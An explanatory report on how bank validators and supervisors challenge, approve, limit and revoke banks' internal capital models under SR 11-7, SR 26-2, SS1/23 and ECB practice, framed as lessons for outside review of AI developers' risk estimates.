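# Effective challenge and supervisory approval of banks' internal risk models, and the lessons for reviewing AI developers' risk models

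## Why banks model their own risk and who checks the models

A bank funds most of its loans and investments with borrowed money, chiefly its customers' deposits. The rest, which regulators call capital, comes mainly from the bank's owners. When borrowers fail to repay, capital absorbs the loss before depositors do, so the law requires every bank to hold a minimum amount of it. That minimum depends on how risky the bank's assets are. Many large banks measure this risk with their own *internal capital models*, which they use to calculate the capital they must hold. To do so, a bank needs permission from its supervisor, the public authority that oversees it, such as the Federal Reserve in the United States, the European Central Bank (ECB) in the euro area or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) in the United Kingdom.

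A bank that measures its own risk has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Two checks counter this incentive. Bank staff who did not build the model review it, and the supervisor decides whether the bank may use it and can later restrict or end that use. Developers of advanced AI systems have a similar incentive when they estimate how their systems could lead to serious harm and how likely that is. Bank supervisors have reviewed banks' own risk estimates since the late 1990s, so people ask whether their methods could guide outside review of AI developers' estimates.

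### What capital is for

Most capital rules begin with the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree on minimum standards that each member writes into its own law. The committee has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, according to the *History of the Basel Committee* published by its host, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS).

Some borrowers default every year, and a bank can forecast the average loss fairly well. It covers that average through the interest it charges and the money it sets aside as provisions. Capital covers the bad years, when losses are far above average. The committee set out this reasoning in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), and conceded that no bank can sensibly hold enough capital to survive losing its whole loan book at once. Supervisors therefore choose how often they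 are willing to see a bank fail. For loans, the committee chose a confidence level of 99.9% over one year, which means that if the model is right, losses should exceed the bank's provisions and capital combined in one year out of a thousand.

The same note says banks want to hold as little capital as they can, because a smaller buffer frees money for profitable investment.

### The same loans, half the capital

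Regulators set a bank's minimum capital as a percentage of its *risk-weighted assets* (RWA), the total of its assets after each is multiplied by a weight for its risk. Under the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, total capital must be at least 8% of RWA.

In the *standardised approach*, the rules set the weights. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* sets the weight for a loan to a company at 20% if the company has a top credit rating, 150% if its rating is very poor, and usually 100% if it has no rating. Alternatively, a bank can derive the weights from its own estimates, with the supervisor's approval.

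Suppose a bank has lent €10 billion to unrated companies. At a weight of 100%, its RWA are €10 billion and it must hold 8% of that, €800 million, in capital. If the bank gets permission to use a model that yields an average weight of 50%, its RWA fall to €5 billion and the requirement to €400 million. The loans are the same, but the bank can now lend the other €400 million or pay it out to shareholders.

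The capital saving is usually larger in practice, because 8% is the international minimum. The ECB (2025) put the overall capital requirements and guidance for the banks it supervises at 15.6% of RWA for 2026. At that rate, the model in the example would save the bank €780 million in capital.

Two other rules can shrink the gain. The Basel Committee's *output floor* prevents a bank's total capital requirement, when calculated with models, from falling below 72.5% of the standardised figure. If these loans were the bank's only business, its RWA could not drop below €7.25 billion once the floor was fully in force, and it would need €580 million of capital at 8%. The leverage ratio is a separate minimum that does not depend on risk weights. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, leverage requirements increasingly oblige banks to hold more capital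 than the risk-weighted rules do. When that happens, a bank gains little or nothing from a lower risk weight until the leverage requirement loosens.

There is still a good case for letting banks model their own risk. The standardised weight is crude because an unrated family firm gets 100% whether it is solid or shaky, so a bank must hold the same capital whichever kind it lends to. Bankers know far more about their borrowers than a rulebook table can capture. According to the BIS, the committee wanted requirements to track underlying risk better and wanted to reward banks for improving their measurement. A modelled weight of 50% may be accurate because the loans are unusually safe, or too low because they are ordinary, and the capital figure alone does not show which. The discussion of reviewers and supervisors below covers how people other than the bank's modellers might tell the difference.

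### Credit, market and operational risk

The largest use of these models is for credit risk, the risk that borrowers do not repay. A bank with approval sorts its borrowers into grades and estimates a *probability of default* (PD) for each grade, the chance that a borrower in that grade defaults within a year. It may also estimate the *loss given default* (LGD), the share of a loan that it loses in a default after selling any collateral. Under the Basel Committee's *internal ratings-based* (IRB) approach, some banks estimate only PD for certain loans and take the other inputs from the supervisor.

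Multiplied together, these numbers give the average loss. With a PD of 1% and an LGD of 40%, a €10 billion portfolio should lose €40 million in a typical year. The capital requirement comes from a formula that the committee fixed and the bank cannot alter. For loans with one year to run it is:

$$K = LGD \times N\left[\frac{G(PD)+\sqrt{R}\,G(0.999)}{\sqrt{1-R}}\right] - PD \times LGD$$

Here K is the capital required per euro lent, N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. R, which the committee also sets, measures how strongly the borrowers' fortunes move together. The term with N turns the ordinary default rate into the rate for a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. Subtracting PD × LGD removes the average loss, which the bank should already have covered. Longer loans carry a further adjustment.

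If R is 20%, a PD of 1% becomes a bad-year default rate of about 14.6%, and the bank needs about €542 million of capital for its €10 billion of loans. If the bank estimates the PD at 0.63% instead, the bad-year rate is about 10.7% and the requirement is about €400 million, the same as under the 50% risk weight in the earlier example. The two estimates differ by fewer than four defaults a year per thousand borrowers, but the capital requirement changes by roughly €140 million. A reviewer with a few calm years of data would struggle to prove which estimate was right.

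Market risk is the risk of losses on bonds, shares, currencies and other traded positions when prices move. The classic measure is *value-at-risk* (VaR), the loss a trading portfolio should exceed only on a stated small share of days. If a bank estimates its one-day 99% VaR at €20 million, it expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred, which is two or three days a year. The current Basel standards base the capital charge on expected shortfall, which the Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology* defines as the average of the losses beyond VaR. VaR is still used for *backtesting*, which compares a model's forecasts with outcomes.

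Operational risk covers fraud, failed computer systems, legal penalties and similar events. Banks could once model this risk as well, but the present Basel rules require them to use the standardised approach.

These models determine a large part of the capital that the banking system must hold, though less than they once did. According to the ECB's *Capital and risks* (2018), more than half of the capital requirements of the roughly 120 largest euro area banks came from internal models. Banks have since retired many models, most of which covered small portfolios. The number of credit rating systems fell 18% between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, but the share of lending that banks modelled fell only 3.3%, according to the ECB's *Supervision of internal models evolves with regulatory developments* (2025). The EBA, the European Union's banking authority, found in June 2026 that the share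 of exposures under internal ratings was still falling slightly.

### The chain of checks

*Model risk* is the danger of harm from decisions that rest on a wrong or misused model. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which the industry knew as SR 11-7, traced it to errors in models and to the use of sound models for purposes they do not suit or without understanding their limits. For example, a probability-of-default (PD) model built on loans to large manufacturers could be accurate for them and badly wrong for restaurants.

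The chain starts with the developer, who chooses the data, the method and the assumptions. Many of these choices require judgement. For instance, if the developer estimates the probability of default from a run of prosperous years, the figure will be low even if the arithmetic is correct.

*Validation* means checking that a model is sound and performs as intended. Under SR 11-7, it was mostly the job of staff who had neither built nor used the model and had no stake in the result. Developers could do some of the testing if an independent person reviewed it critically. The Federal Reserve considered validation especially important in good times, when estimates of risk tend to become too optimistic. It called the underlying standard *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis of a model by objective, informed people who can get it changed.

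Internal audit, the department that checks the bank's controls, comes after the validator. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the text now in force, auditors generally judge whether the bank manages model risk rigorously and follows its own policies. An auditor would check whether validators reviewed the PD model on time and whether anyone acted on what they found, but would not normally rebuild or revalidate the model.

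The supervisor stands outside the bank. The ECB's *Internal models* describes prior authorisation, followed by investigations of particular models and continuous monitoring.

Internal review covers every model that matters to a bank's business, but a bank needs the supervisor's permission only for capital models. SR 11-7 applied to models for valuing investments, planning strategy and running stress tests as well as to models for calculating capital, and a bank did not need the Federal Reserve's approval to use a pricing model. Capital models need permission because the bank's own number replaces one that the rules would otherwise supply. If the supervisor refuses, the bank can use the standardised approach, which usually requires more capital.

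Supervisory approval of a capital model depends partly on the bank's own validation. The Basel Committee includes validation and sound governance in the minimum requirements for using internal ratings, so a bank with weak validators can fail to qualify. Supervisors also rely on the validators' work. Since 1 October 2026, under a reform that the ECB (2026) announced in March, a euro area bank can start using most major changes to its credit models soon after submitting a complete application, provided its own control function credibly confirms that the revised model meets the rules.

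### From 1988 to 2026

The Basel Committee's first capital accord, in July 1988, introduced a minimum capital ratio of 8%, which banks calculated without using their own models. In January 1996 the committee amended the accord to cover market risk and, for the first time, let banks base a capital requirement on internal models. In a press release that December, the Basel Committee (1996) said banks could use either a standardised method or their own models under supervisory guidance, with effect by the end of 1997 at the latest.

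Basel II followed in June 2004 and extended the idea to credit and operational risk. Supervisors then had far more models to approve, often for the same bank in several countries.

According to the BIS, many people lost faith in banks' reported risk-weighted ratios at the peak of the 2007–09 financial crisis, and the committee's studies later found worrying variation in how banks calculated RWA. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7 on 4 April 2011. In December 2017 the committee finished Basel III, its response to the crisis. The final package restricted internal models, ended their use for operational risk and added the output floor.

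The package has been slow to reach national law. The Basel standards formally took effect in January 2023, but the US rules to implement the final package were still proposals in July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. A jurisdiction can also comply fully with the Basel framework without allowing internal models, by offering its banks only the standardised approaches.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps the term "effective challenge", but supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from the guidance.

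## What "effective challenge" requires of the people who review a model

SR 11-7, the guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in 2011, went into far more detail about how to review a model than the text that replaced it in April 2026. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted SR 11-7 in 2017, mainly for banks with at least $1 billion in assets.

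In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve wrote that effective challenge depends on reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers must want to find a model's faults, know enough to find them, and have the standing to get them fixed. Any bank can claim that its reviewers meet these conditions, so the guidance also gave banks and examiners some ways to check.

### Incentives

When a validator finds a serious fault, the model's launch is delayed and the colleagues who developed it have to redo their work. If the model would have lowered the bank's capital requirement, the finding also costs the bank money.

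SR 11-7's main remedy was to separate validators from the people who built and used a model. The Federal Reserve also wanted banks to base validators' pay and appraisals on how good, critical and unbiased their work was, and to build a culture in which staff could question decisions. Pay can undo the benefit of separating validators. If a bank gives them a bonus for clearing forty models a year, they have a reason to be lenient even if nobody tells them to be, because every objection takes time and makes the bonus harder to earn.

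Separate reporting lines could support independence, but the Federal Reserve said in 2011 that independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes", because a bank might find other ways to keep its reviewers objective. The evidence was how complete and clear the documentation was, which problems objective reviewers had found, and what management had done about them. By this test, a validation department's independence would look doubtful if it passed every model for five years on the strength of two-page reports, even if it reported to a different executive from the developers.

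The test can't distinguish timid reviewers from reviewers of good models, because both may find nothing wrong. Someone with the skill to judge has to read the reports to tell the difference.

### Competence

Validators needed technical skill, often a great deal, and knowledge of the business that used the model. A statistician who has never worked with restaurant loans could confirm that a probability-of-default (PD) model fits its data but miss that the data come from chains with strong parent companies, while the bank now lends to single-site owners.

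The Federal Reserve called a model's developer an important source of information, but said validators could not rely on the developer as their only source or as an objective one. It therefore wanted documentation detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked, its limits and its assumptions. It acknowledged that developers who know a model well may see little value in writing this down, and told banks to give them a reason to do it.

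A bank that lacked the skills could hire outside reviewers, who might have knowledge that its own staff did not. But they cost money and needed time to learn the bank's data and systems, and someone inside the bank still had to be able to understand and evaluate their results.

SR 11-7 set an outcome test for reviewers' independence but not for their competence. Internal auditors had most of the responsibility for judging competence, and they needed enough modelling expertise to do it.

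### Influence

Even a skilled, independent validator achieves little if the bank can ignore the report. Under SR 11-7, validators needed explicit authority to challenge developers and users and to escalate their findings. The person they reported to needed enough stature to get problems fixed promptly and properly. Staff who controlled model risk needed the power to restrict a model's use.

Titles, rank and reporting lines could all indicate influence. The Federal Reserve also named stronger evidence, "a pattern of actual instances" in which validation had led the bank to make appropriate changes to a model or how it used one. A record of changes is harder to fake than an organisation chart. If validators raised thirty objections in two years and the bank acted on none, they have little influence, whatever their rank. But a bank could accept every complaint about missing paperwork and refuse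 every one that would raise its capital requirement, so an examiner has to look at which objections the bank accepted as well as how many.

### Why the model's users cannot do the job

The people who use a model every day know the business and notice odd results. The Federal Reserve valued their questions but warned that users are less likely to challenge results that favor them.

For the €10 billion loan portfolio in the previous section, the bank must hold roughly €140 million more capital if the PD is 1% instead of 0.63%. The lending managers therefore have good reason to ask whether 1% is too high, but are unlikely to ask whether 0.63% is too low.

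Users also concentrate on the parts of a model that affect their own results or pay, and may not object to a model if changing it looks expensive or difficult. Some may conclude that a model carries little risk because decisions based on it have gone well for the bank. The Federal Reserve therefore told banks to seek criticism from outside the business line as well.

### The three parts of validation

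Validators start with *conceptual soundness*, the quality of the model's design. For a PD model, they would ask why the developers chose these variables, whether the loans in the data resemble the bank's present loans, and what results other methods would have given. They would also vary the inputs. If leaving out one year of data moves the PD from 0.63% to 1%, the model is unstable. Under SR 11-7, validators also checked the developers' judgement calls, which had to be systematic and documented.

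Banks sometimes defend a doubtful model by arguing that it errs on the safe side. The Federal Reserve wanted evidence for that claim too. Picking an extreme point on a distribution is not cautious if the developers estimated the distribution wrongly, which might happen if they fitted it to calm years. Too much caution also causes problems, because users may start to discount the model's results and developers may stop improving it.

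*Ongoing monitoring* begins when the bank starts using the model. It includes process verification, which means checking that the data feeds remain accurate, that only approved people can alter the code, and that the system logs every change. It also includes benchmarking, which compares the model's output with estimates from other models or data. A gap is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove the model wrong, since the benchmark is only another prediction. Close agreement also calls for some caution, because both models may rest on the same few years of data.

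Monitoring also covers overrides, the cases in which staff use their own judgement instead of the model's output. If loan officers often override a credit model, or if their overrides regularly prove more accurate than the model, it probably needs rebuilding.

*Outcomes analysis* compares a model's output with what happened. Backtesting is the best-known form. When a bank adjusts a model, it can also compare the old and new versions against real results. If the new version does no better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the old one. Some forecasts look so far ahead that a proper test takes years. For those, the Federal Reserve recommended early-warning measures soon after launch, but not as a substitute for the full test.

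Banks had to apply the same principles to models they bought. A vendor may keep its code secret, so validators had to rely more on benchmarking and on varying the inputs to see how the output changed. They also had to compare the model's forecasts with the bank's own results.

### When a bank had to restrict or reject a model

Under SR 11-7, if validators found significant deficiencies in a model, the bank was to keep it out of use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies were fixed. If they were too severe to fix within the model's framework, the bank was to reject the model.

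If a bank had too little data to validate a new model properly, it could still use the model, but it had to record the gap, tell users and senior management, and put other controls in place. Control staff could also grant temporary exceptions to the usual validation procedures, with safeguards such as deadlines and limits on use.

After approval, banks had to review every model at least once a year to check whether it was working and whether the existing validation was sufficient. This review could simply affirm earlier work, but the Federal Reserve described a full revalidation at some fixed interval as good practice.

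Internal auditors then checked the timing of validations, whether the bank's inventory of models was accurate and complete, and how the bank set and monitored limits on model use. They also assessed the validators' objectivity, competence and standing, to find out whether the validators had the right incentives to discover and report problems. Auditors who had done some of the validation could not help assess the overall framework. The internal auditors reported their findings to the board or its delegate.

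### What SR 26-2 kept and what it dropped

SR 26-2 keeps effective challenge, and the people who carry it out still need expertise, independence and influence. It also keeps the three parts of validation and the advice to consider models together as well as individually, since several may share an assumption or a data source and go wrong at the same time.

SR 26-2 has a narrower scope than the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve expects it to be relevant to banks below the $30 billion threshold only if they have significant exposure to model risk. A "model" must now be a complex method, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that applies fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. In 2011 the agencies singled out user-built spreadsheets as especially prone to model risk. SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry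 out tasks with some autonomy) as "novel and rapidly evolving", though it covers other machine-learning models. In April the agencies planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

Banks also have more discretion over how closely to examine each model. They judge a model's *materiality* from its purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the portfolio it affects. If a bank deems a model immaterial, it may only need to list the model and monitor its performance. Models that serve regulatory requirements generally count as riskier, so capital models should still be among those examined most closely.

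The Federal Reserve now says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This is a smaller change than it looks, because the 2011 text already treated reporting lines as only a support for independence. The larger change is that SR 26-2 no longer mentions the evidence used to judge rigour, which was the problems reviewers found, management's response to them, and the record of models the bank changed.

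SR 26-2 also omits the annual review and the instruction to reject a model that the bank cannot fix. If a model performs poorly, the bank should consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding it. Validation "generally" comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent business need can use the model first, with extra care and controls. The text no longer links validators' pay to the quality of their work. It assigns no duties to the board or senior management, and it drops the warnings about one-sided criticism from users and about optimism in good times. It mentions internal audit only "in cases where" a bank includes it in managing model risk, and it no longer includes the task of assessing the validators.

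The legal change is modest. SR 11-7 was also formally non-binding, but, as Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) points out, its repeated references to supervisory expectations left doubt about what would happen to a bank that fell short. SR 26-2 removes that doubt by stating that non-compliance will not bring supervisory criticism. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) words this slightly differently, stating that non-compliance "alone" will not. This is consistent with a footnote in SR 26-2 that lets supervisors act on legal violations or unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. Supervisors can therefore still intervene when a bank's modelling endangers it, but they have to show the danger and not just a departure from the guidance.

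In 2011 the Federal Reserve noted that the US capital rules for banks with advanced internal models contained their own explicit validation requirements. The new guidance does not repeal those rules, so its looser text matters most for models that need no supervisor's permission, such as those a bank uses to price loans or plan its strategy.

### The case for the change and the case against

One reason the agencies gave was proportionality. A bank with a few simple models does not need the same controls as a global trading house. SR 11-7 already allowed for that, but smaller banks evidently still felt pressed, because the OCC set out in *Bulletin 2025-26* (2025) to reduce "unintended regulatory burden" on banks with up to $30 billion in assets. The OCC told them that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

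Another complaint was that validation had become box-ticking. According to RiskTemplate (2026), a vendor's blog, validation teams applied fixed annual cycles to models that updated in real time, and could not get clear answers about whether a use of a large language model counted as a "model". The same blog quoted Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, who said the old guidance had "created a great deal of regulatory uncertainty" and hurt banks' ability to innovate. In 2021, however, the association had said that the guidance worked well and should stay as it was, though it asked for clearer advice on when and how often to validate (ABA Banking Journal, 2021).

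The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, called for the repeal of SR 11-7, but senior model risk executives at US banks disagreed, according to *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’*, an article on the trade site Risk.net. The executives wanted consistent supervision and audit. Both sides had an interest in the matter, since the guidance underpinned the executives' departments and the lobby group wanted lower costs. But the executives also knew best how the guidance worked day to day, and their request suggests that much of the trouble came from uneven enforcement, which shortening the text does not fix.

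The sharpest criticism concerns leverage inside the bank. On Compliance Podcast Network's *Compliance into the Weeds*, Tom Fox and Matt Kelly argued that thin, principles-based language had replaced clear expectations and left management to decide what was material. They compared the new 12-page document with 109 pages of earlier OCC guidance. The comparison overstates the cut to the core text, which was previously 18 pages in the FDIC's edition. But the OCC also withdrew the model risk booklet in its examiners' handbook, so the detail has gone.

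Their point about management is more convincing. In a dispute with the head of lending, a validator could once cite federal guidance, SR 11-7, under which the bank should not use the model until its faults were fixed. The validator can now cite a text under which corrective action "may be warranted". The head of lending may also have argued that the model is immaterial and needs no full review. A weak validation department has lost some of its outside support, though a strong one will manage without the old wording.

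How banks use the new freedom depends partly on what they think validators are for. KPMG, the consultancy, welcomed the end of the annual requirement because model risk teams could now act as an "agile business partner". Speed is a fair aim for a team that spends its time re-approving harmless models, but partnership is harder to reconcile with SR 11-7, which separated validators from the business so that they would not share its stake in approval. A practitioner in ProSight's *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook* concluded more narrowly that a bank can defend using outside validators if they have the expertise and authority to challenge the model's owners and developers.

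### The British version

The United Kingdom's counterpart, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, also uses the phrase "effective challenge". It took effect on 17 May 2024.

| | SR 11-7 (2011–2026) | SR 26-2 (since April 2026) | SS1/23 (since May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main scope | All banks the Federal Reserve supervised, in proportion to their use of models | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets | Banks with permission to use internal capital models |
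| Validators' independence | Separation, pay and culture, judged by results | "Sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" | Separate reporting lines and access to the board |
| Regular review | At least once a year | No set frequency | Frequency depends on the model's risk tier |
| Seriously flawed model | Fix, use under tight constraints, or reject | Consider adjusting or rebuilding | Consider restricting it or prohibiting some uses |
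| Board | Approves policies and reviews them yearly, itself or through delegates | No stated duties | Sets limits on model risk and challenges the most important models |

The PRA accepts that a bank can keep validators impartial in several ways, such as different pay arrangements or a second reviewer. But it expects separate reporting lines at every bank that SS1/23 covers, because all of them have internal capital models. A named senior manager is accountable for the whole framework, including effective challenge. Each bank must also assess itself against the principles every year and report the results and any plans to fix shortcomings to its board.

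In other respects SS1/23 is as flexible as SR 26-2. During the consultation, banks asked the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) to set a minimum frequency for validating their least important models. The PRA refused, saying that a single minimum would not suit every bank or type of model. The British definition of a model is broader than either American one because it includes methods with qualitative output. The PRA wanted it to cover AI tools such as those that recommend products to customers. The PRA also tells banks to consider applying SS1/23's principles to complex rule-based algorithms that affect important decisions, which can fall outside SR 26-2.

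Six days after the American agencies loosened their guidance, the British regulator widened the role of its own, SS1/23. Banks with internal capital models now also assess their stress-test models, which estimate losses in an imagined crisis such as a deep recession, against SS1/23 instead of a separate, older statement. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026) presents the change as the removal of a duplicate requirement. Lagan, in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*, an article for the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, called it a genuine tightening. Both descriptions are fair, because banks now write one assessment instead of two, but against a more demanding text. For example, when staff adjust a stress model's result by judgement, they now need documented criteria for calculating and removing the adjustment.

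In the same document, the Prudential Regulation Authority confirmed that a bank need not meet SS1/23 to obtain permission for a capital model, but must comply within twelve months of its first permission. The quality of the bank's validation still affects the decision because, as the regulator explained in 2023, its reviews of capital models rely on assessments of model development and independent validation.

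### Why the text is not enough

Validators can cite a written standard in an argument, and examiners can use it as a list of things to ask for. But the standard can't show whether a bank's validators ever stopped a model. The evidence that mattered most under SR 11-7, such as validation reports and the record of changed models, is in banks' own files. In Britain, each bank's self-assessment goes to its board, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) sees it only on request. In 2023 the PRA also planned to assess the frameworks and practices of a sample of banks in the first year after SS1/23 took effect.

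Two banks could have identical policies but respond very differently when a validator objects to a profitable model. An inspector has to read the files and test the models to see the difference. The ECB's inspectors did this at 65 banks and recorded how often the validation units fell short.

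## How supervisors approve a capital model and keep it under review

Inspectors usually get to read a bank's files because the bank has asked for permission to use a new capital model or change an existing one. The bank carries the burden of proof. For credit risk, the Basel Committee requires it to satisfy its supervisor that the model predicts well, has no known material bias and will not distort the capital requirement. The bank must keep meeting the conditions for as long as it uses the model.

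Suppose the lender with €10 billion of loans to unrated companies wants to replace the standardised weight of 100% with weights based on its own PD estimates. Its supervisor will examine both the PDs and the organisation that produces them.

### What the bank needs before it applies

The lender must have a credit risk control unit that is independent of the staff who make the loans and is responsible for the design and performance of the rating system. Someone who does not stand to gain from a loan must assign or approve the borrower's rating. The system must have at least seven grades for borrowers not in default. Internal audit or an equally independent department must review the system every year. The same requirements apply to a model bought from a vendor.

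For market risk, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* also allows the supervisor to approve a model only if it judges that the bank has enough people skilled in sophisticated models in risk control and audit as well as in trading. The risk control unit must report directly to senior management, and a separate unit must validate every model at the start and at least once a year. The credit rules are less strict about this separation, because the credit risk control unit takes part in both developing and validating the rating models. The PRA is stricter and requires separate reporting lines for validators.

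A bank could also save capital by using its model only for business where the model gives a lower capital requirement. The committee therefore bars lenders from moving borrowers between rating systems to minimise capital. It also bars a bank from keeping a trading desk on the standardised approach on the grounds that it requires less capital. The bank must explain its choice of desks in writing, and the supervisor has to judge whether that explanation is the real one. A desk left out of the model cannot switch to it for at least a year.

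### The use test

The *use test* requires a bank to run its business on the estimates it uses for capital. The bank's ratings and PDs must play an essential role in approving loans, managing risk and allocating capital internally. The committee does not accept a rating system that a bank built only to qualify for lower capital requirements.

The Basel Committee's *Credit risk* (2026) explains why. If a bank uses its estimates only for capital, it may aim for low estimates rather than accurate ones. If it also uses them to make decisions, errors cost it money. Suppose the lender's true PD is 1% but its model gives 0.63%. A bank that prices its loans on the model's figure expects to lose about €25 million a year but loses about €40 million, so it undercharges borrowers by roughly €15 million a year. If it uses the low figure only for capital, it avoids that cost and still holds €140 million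 less capital than the true PD would require.

This pressure does not always outweigh the incentive to underestimate risk. If a euro of capital costs the lender ten cents a year more than a borrowed euro, holding €140 million less capital saves it €14 million a year, almost as much as it loses through mispricing. The saving starts at once, while the bad loans may take years to appear.

The committee allows a bank's capital estimates to differ from the ones it uses internally if the bank can justify the differences. For instance, the capital rules impose minimum probabilities of default and require loss estimates that reflect a downturn, and a bank may have good reasons not to price loans on either. Supervisors look for links between the two sets of estimates, such as shared data and computer systems, and for evidence that staff have challenged the estimates while using them. They become suspicious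 if the capital estimates rest on poorer data than the internal ones, or if nobody at the bank would notice the capital estimates getting worse.

A bank can fall short in one business process and still pass the test, so the result depends heavily on the supervisor's judgement. The test works best at detecting a model that exists only for the regulator, and is much less effective when a bank sincerely believes an optimistic figure and runs its business on it.

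### Evidence of past performance

To qualify, the lender must have spent at least three years using a rating system broadly in line with the Basel requirements. That experience shows that staff know how to work with the system, but not that its estimated probabilities of default are right, especially if few companies failed in that time.

Some portfolios, such as loans to governments or to other banks, have so few defaults that their record is weak evidence for or against a model. The committee does not exclude these portfolios. A bank can pool its data with other banks, merge similar grades or compare its ratings with outside sources. If its best estimate is still too unreliable, the bank can use the upper end of the plausible range. The supervisor has to judge whether the bank took reasonable steps, because there are too few defaults to test the result.

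Traded positions produce evidence much faster because prices move every day. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires a bank seeking approval to supply a one-year report on backtesting and on a test that compares the daily profit or loss implied by the risk model with the figure from the bank's own pricing systems. The supervisor can also require a period of live testing before the model affects capital.

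US capital rules require banks with advanced internal models to complete a *parallel run* of at least four consecutive quarters. Each bank calculates its capital ratios both with its models and under the ordinary rules, and reports both sets to its supervisor. Only the ordinary figures count until the supervisor gives permission to use the models. A parallel run exposes faults in data and systems, and shows how much the models would reduce the bank's required capital. But a year is too short to test an estimate of the probability of default (PD) unless the year includes a recession.

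### The investigation

In the euro area, a bank seeking its first permission tells the ECB at least four months ahead when it intends to apply, and sends a preliminary package at least two months ahead, according to the ECB's *Internal model investigations*. The Central Bank of Ireland says the full application includes the bank's own development, validation and audit documents, and its self-assessment against EU law and the ECB's guide to internal models. In August 2023 the ECB reported that banks were still postponing or cancelling too many applications, and that some withdrew theirs during an investigation.

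After a kick-off meeting, model experts work at the bank. They study the loans the model covers and what drives their risk, and they check the data and computer systems. They test how well the model predicts, including in hypothetical market conditions, and look at how the bank uses and validates it. Where feasible, they challenge the model's results.

The ECB's on-site investigations of all kinds took an average of 29 weeks from kick-off to final report in 2026, down from 33 weeks in 2025 (Mercier, Ripoll Sánchez and Kostribova, 2026, *More risk-focused and effective on-site investigations*). Inspectors spend 4 to 16 of those weeks on site.

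The final report lists every deficiency as a *finding*, graded from F1 (low severity) to F4 (very high). The ECB's Supervisory Board must endorse any draft decision on the model before the Governing Council, the ECB's top decision-making body, adopts it.

### Obligations, limitations and revocation

The ECB can respond to a finding with a *recommendation*, an *obligation* or a *limitation*. According to Management Solutions (2021), a consultancy, the ECB used letters to issue recommendations in its large review of internal models, telling banks that some of their practices did not match its reading of the rules. It imposed obligations through formal supervisory decisions. An obligation legally binds the bank to fix the deficiency by a deadline, which depends on how severe the problem is and how hard it is to fix.

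A limitation restricts the model's use or output until the bank has fixed the fault. Suppose inspectors find that the lender left a bad year out of its data and that its PD should be about 1%, not 0.63%. The ECB could order the lender to multiply its PDs by 1.6. The lender could keep using the model, but its capital requirement would rise from about €400 million to about €540 million. It could have avoided the order by adding a *margin of conservatism*, an allowance for known weaknesses in the data and method, to its own estimate.

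Limitations cost banks far more than fines do. In *Severity over quantity. Drivers of supervisory capital add-ons in internal ratings-based models*, Beyer and Kund counted 267 investigations between 2014 and 2020 that ended in a limitation on a credit model. Together, these limitations forced banks to hold tens of billions of euros in additional capital, while the ECB's fines over the same period came to €44.3 million.

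Beyer and Kund also studied 50 banks to find out what determined the size of a limitation. It depended on F4 findings, the most severe grade, which tended to concern how banks handled their data. The number of less severe findings made no measurable difference. This supports concentrating on the worst faults, though it does not prove that small faults are harmless. The same supervisors also grade the findings and set the limitations, so part of the link may only show that they are consistent.

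If a bank falls out of compliance, the Basel Committee requires it either to show that the effect is immaterial or to agree a plan with its supervisor to return to compliance. In the meantime, the supervisor considers whether the bank should hold extra capital. If the plan is inadequate or the bank does not carry it out, the supervisor reconsiders the bank's eligibility to use internal ratings. If the supervisor withdraws permission (*revocation*), the bank returns to the standardised approach.

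Revocation would raise the lender's requirement from €400 million to €800 million. A supervisor might hesitate to do that to a bank that is already weak, but it could use a limitation to raise the requirement by less. The market risk rules give supervisors less discretion. A trading desk that fails either of the two tests must use the standardised approach, and it cannot return to the model until it passes both again.

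A supervisor can also fine a bank for using a model without permission. Grant Thornton's *RWA accuracy* describes a €6.2 million ECB penalty for a bank that applied an internal model to options on government bonds for six quarters. The bank knew that its permission did not cover them.

Fixing ordinary faults takes a long time. At the end of 2025 the euro area's largest banks had about 12,000 supervisory measures outstanding, roughly 100 per bank (Narring, Catarineu Rabell and colleagues, 2026, *Timely remediation for more resilient banks*). These are actions that supervisors have asked banks to take in every area of supervision, not only models. Supervisors had begun to close more measures than they opened, partly because banks could now close low-severity ones themselves without sending in evidence. In October 2026 the ECB was due to begin a one-off review of the remaining measures so that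 its staff could stop following up minor findings.

### Changing a model after approval

Banks revise their models as their data and customers change, so approval of only the first version would soon be out of date. The Basel market risk rules therefore require approval before any significant change. In the euro area, a bank also needs approval for material changes to its credit models and for material *extensions*, which apply an approved model to further loans or to another company in the group. For smaller changes, it only has to notify the ECB, before or after making them, as the ECB's *Instructions for supervised entities filling in NMC notification forms* explain.

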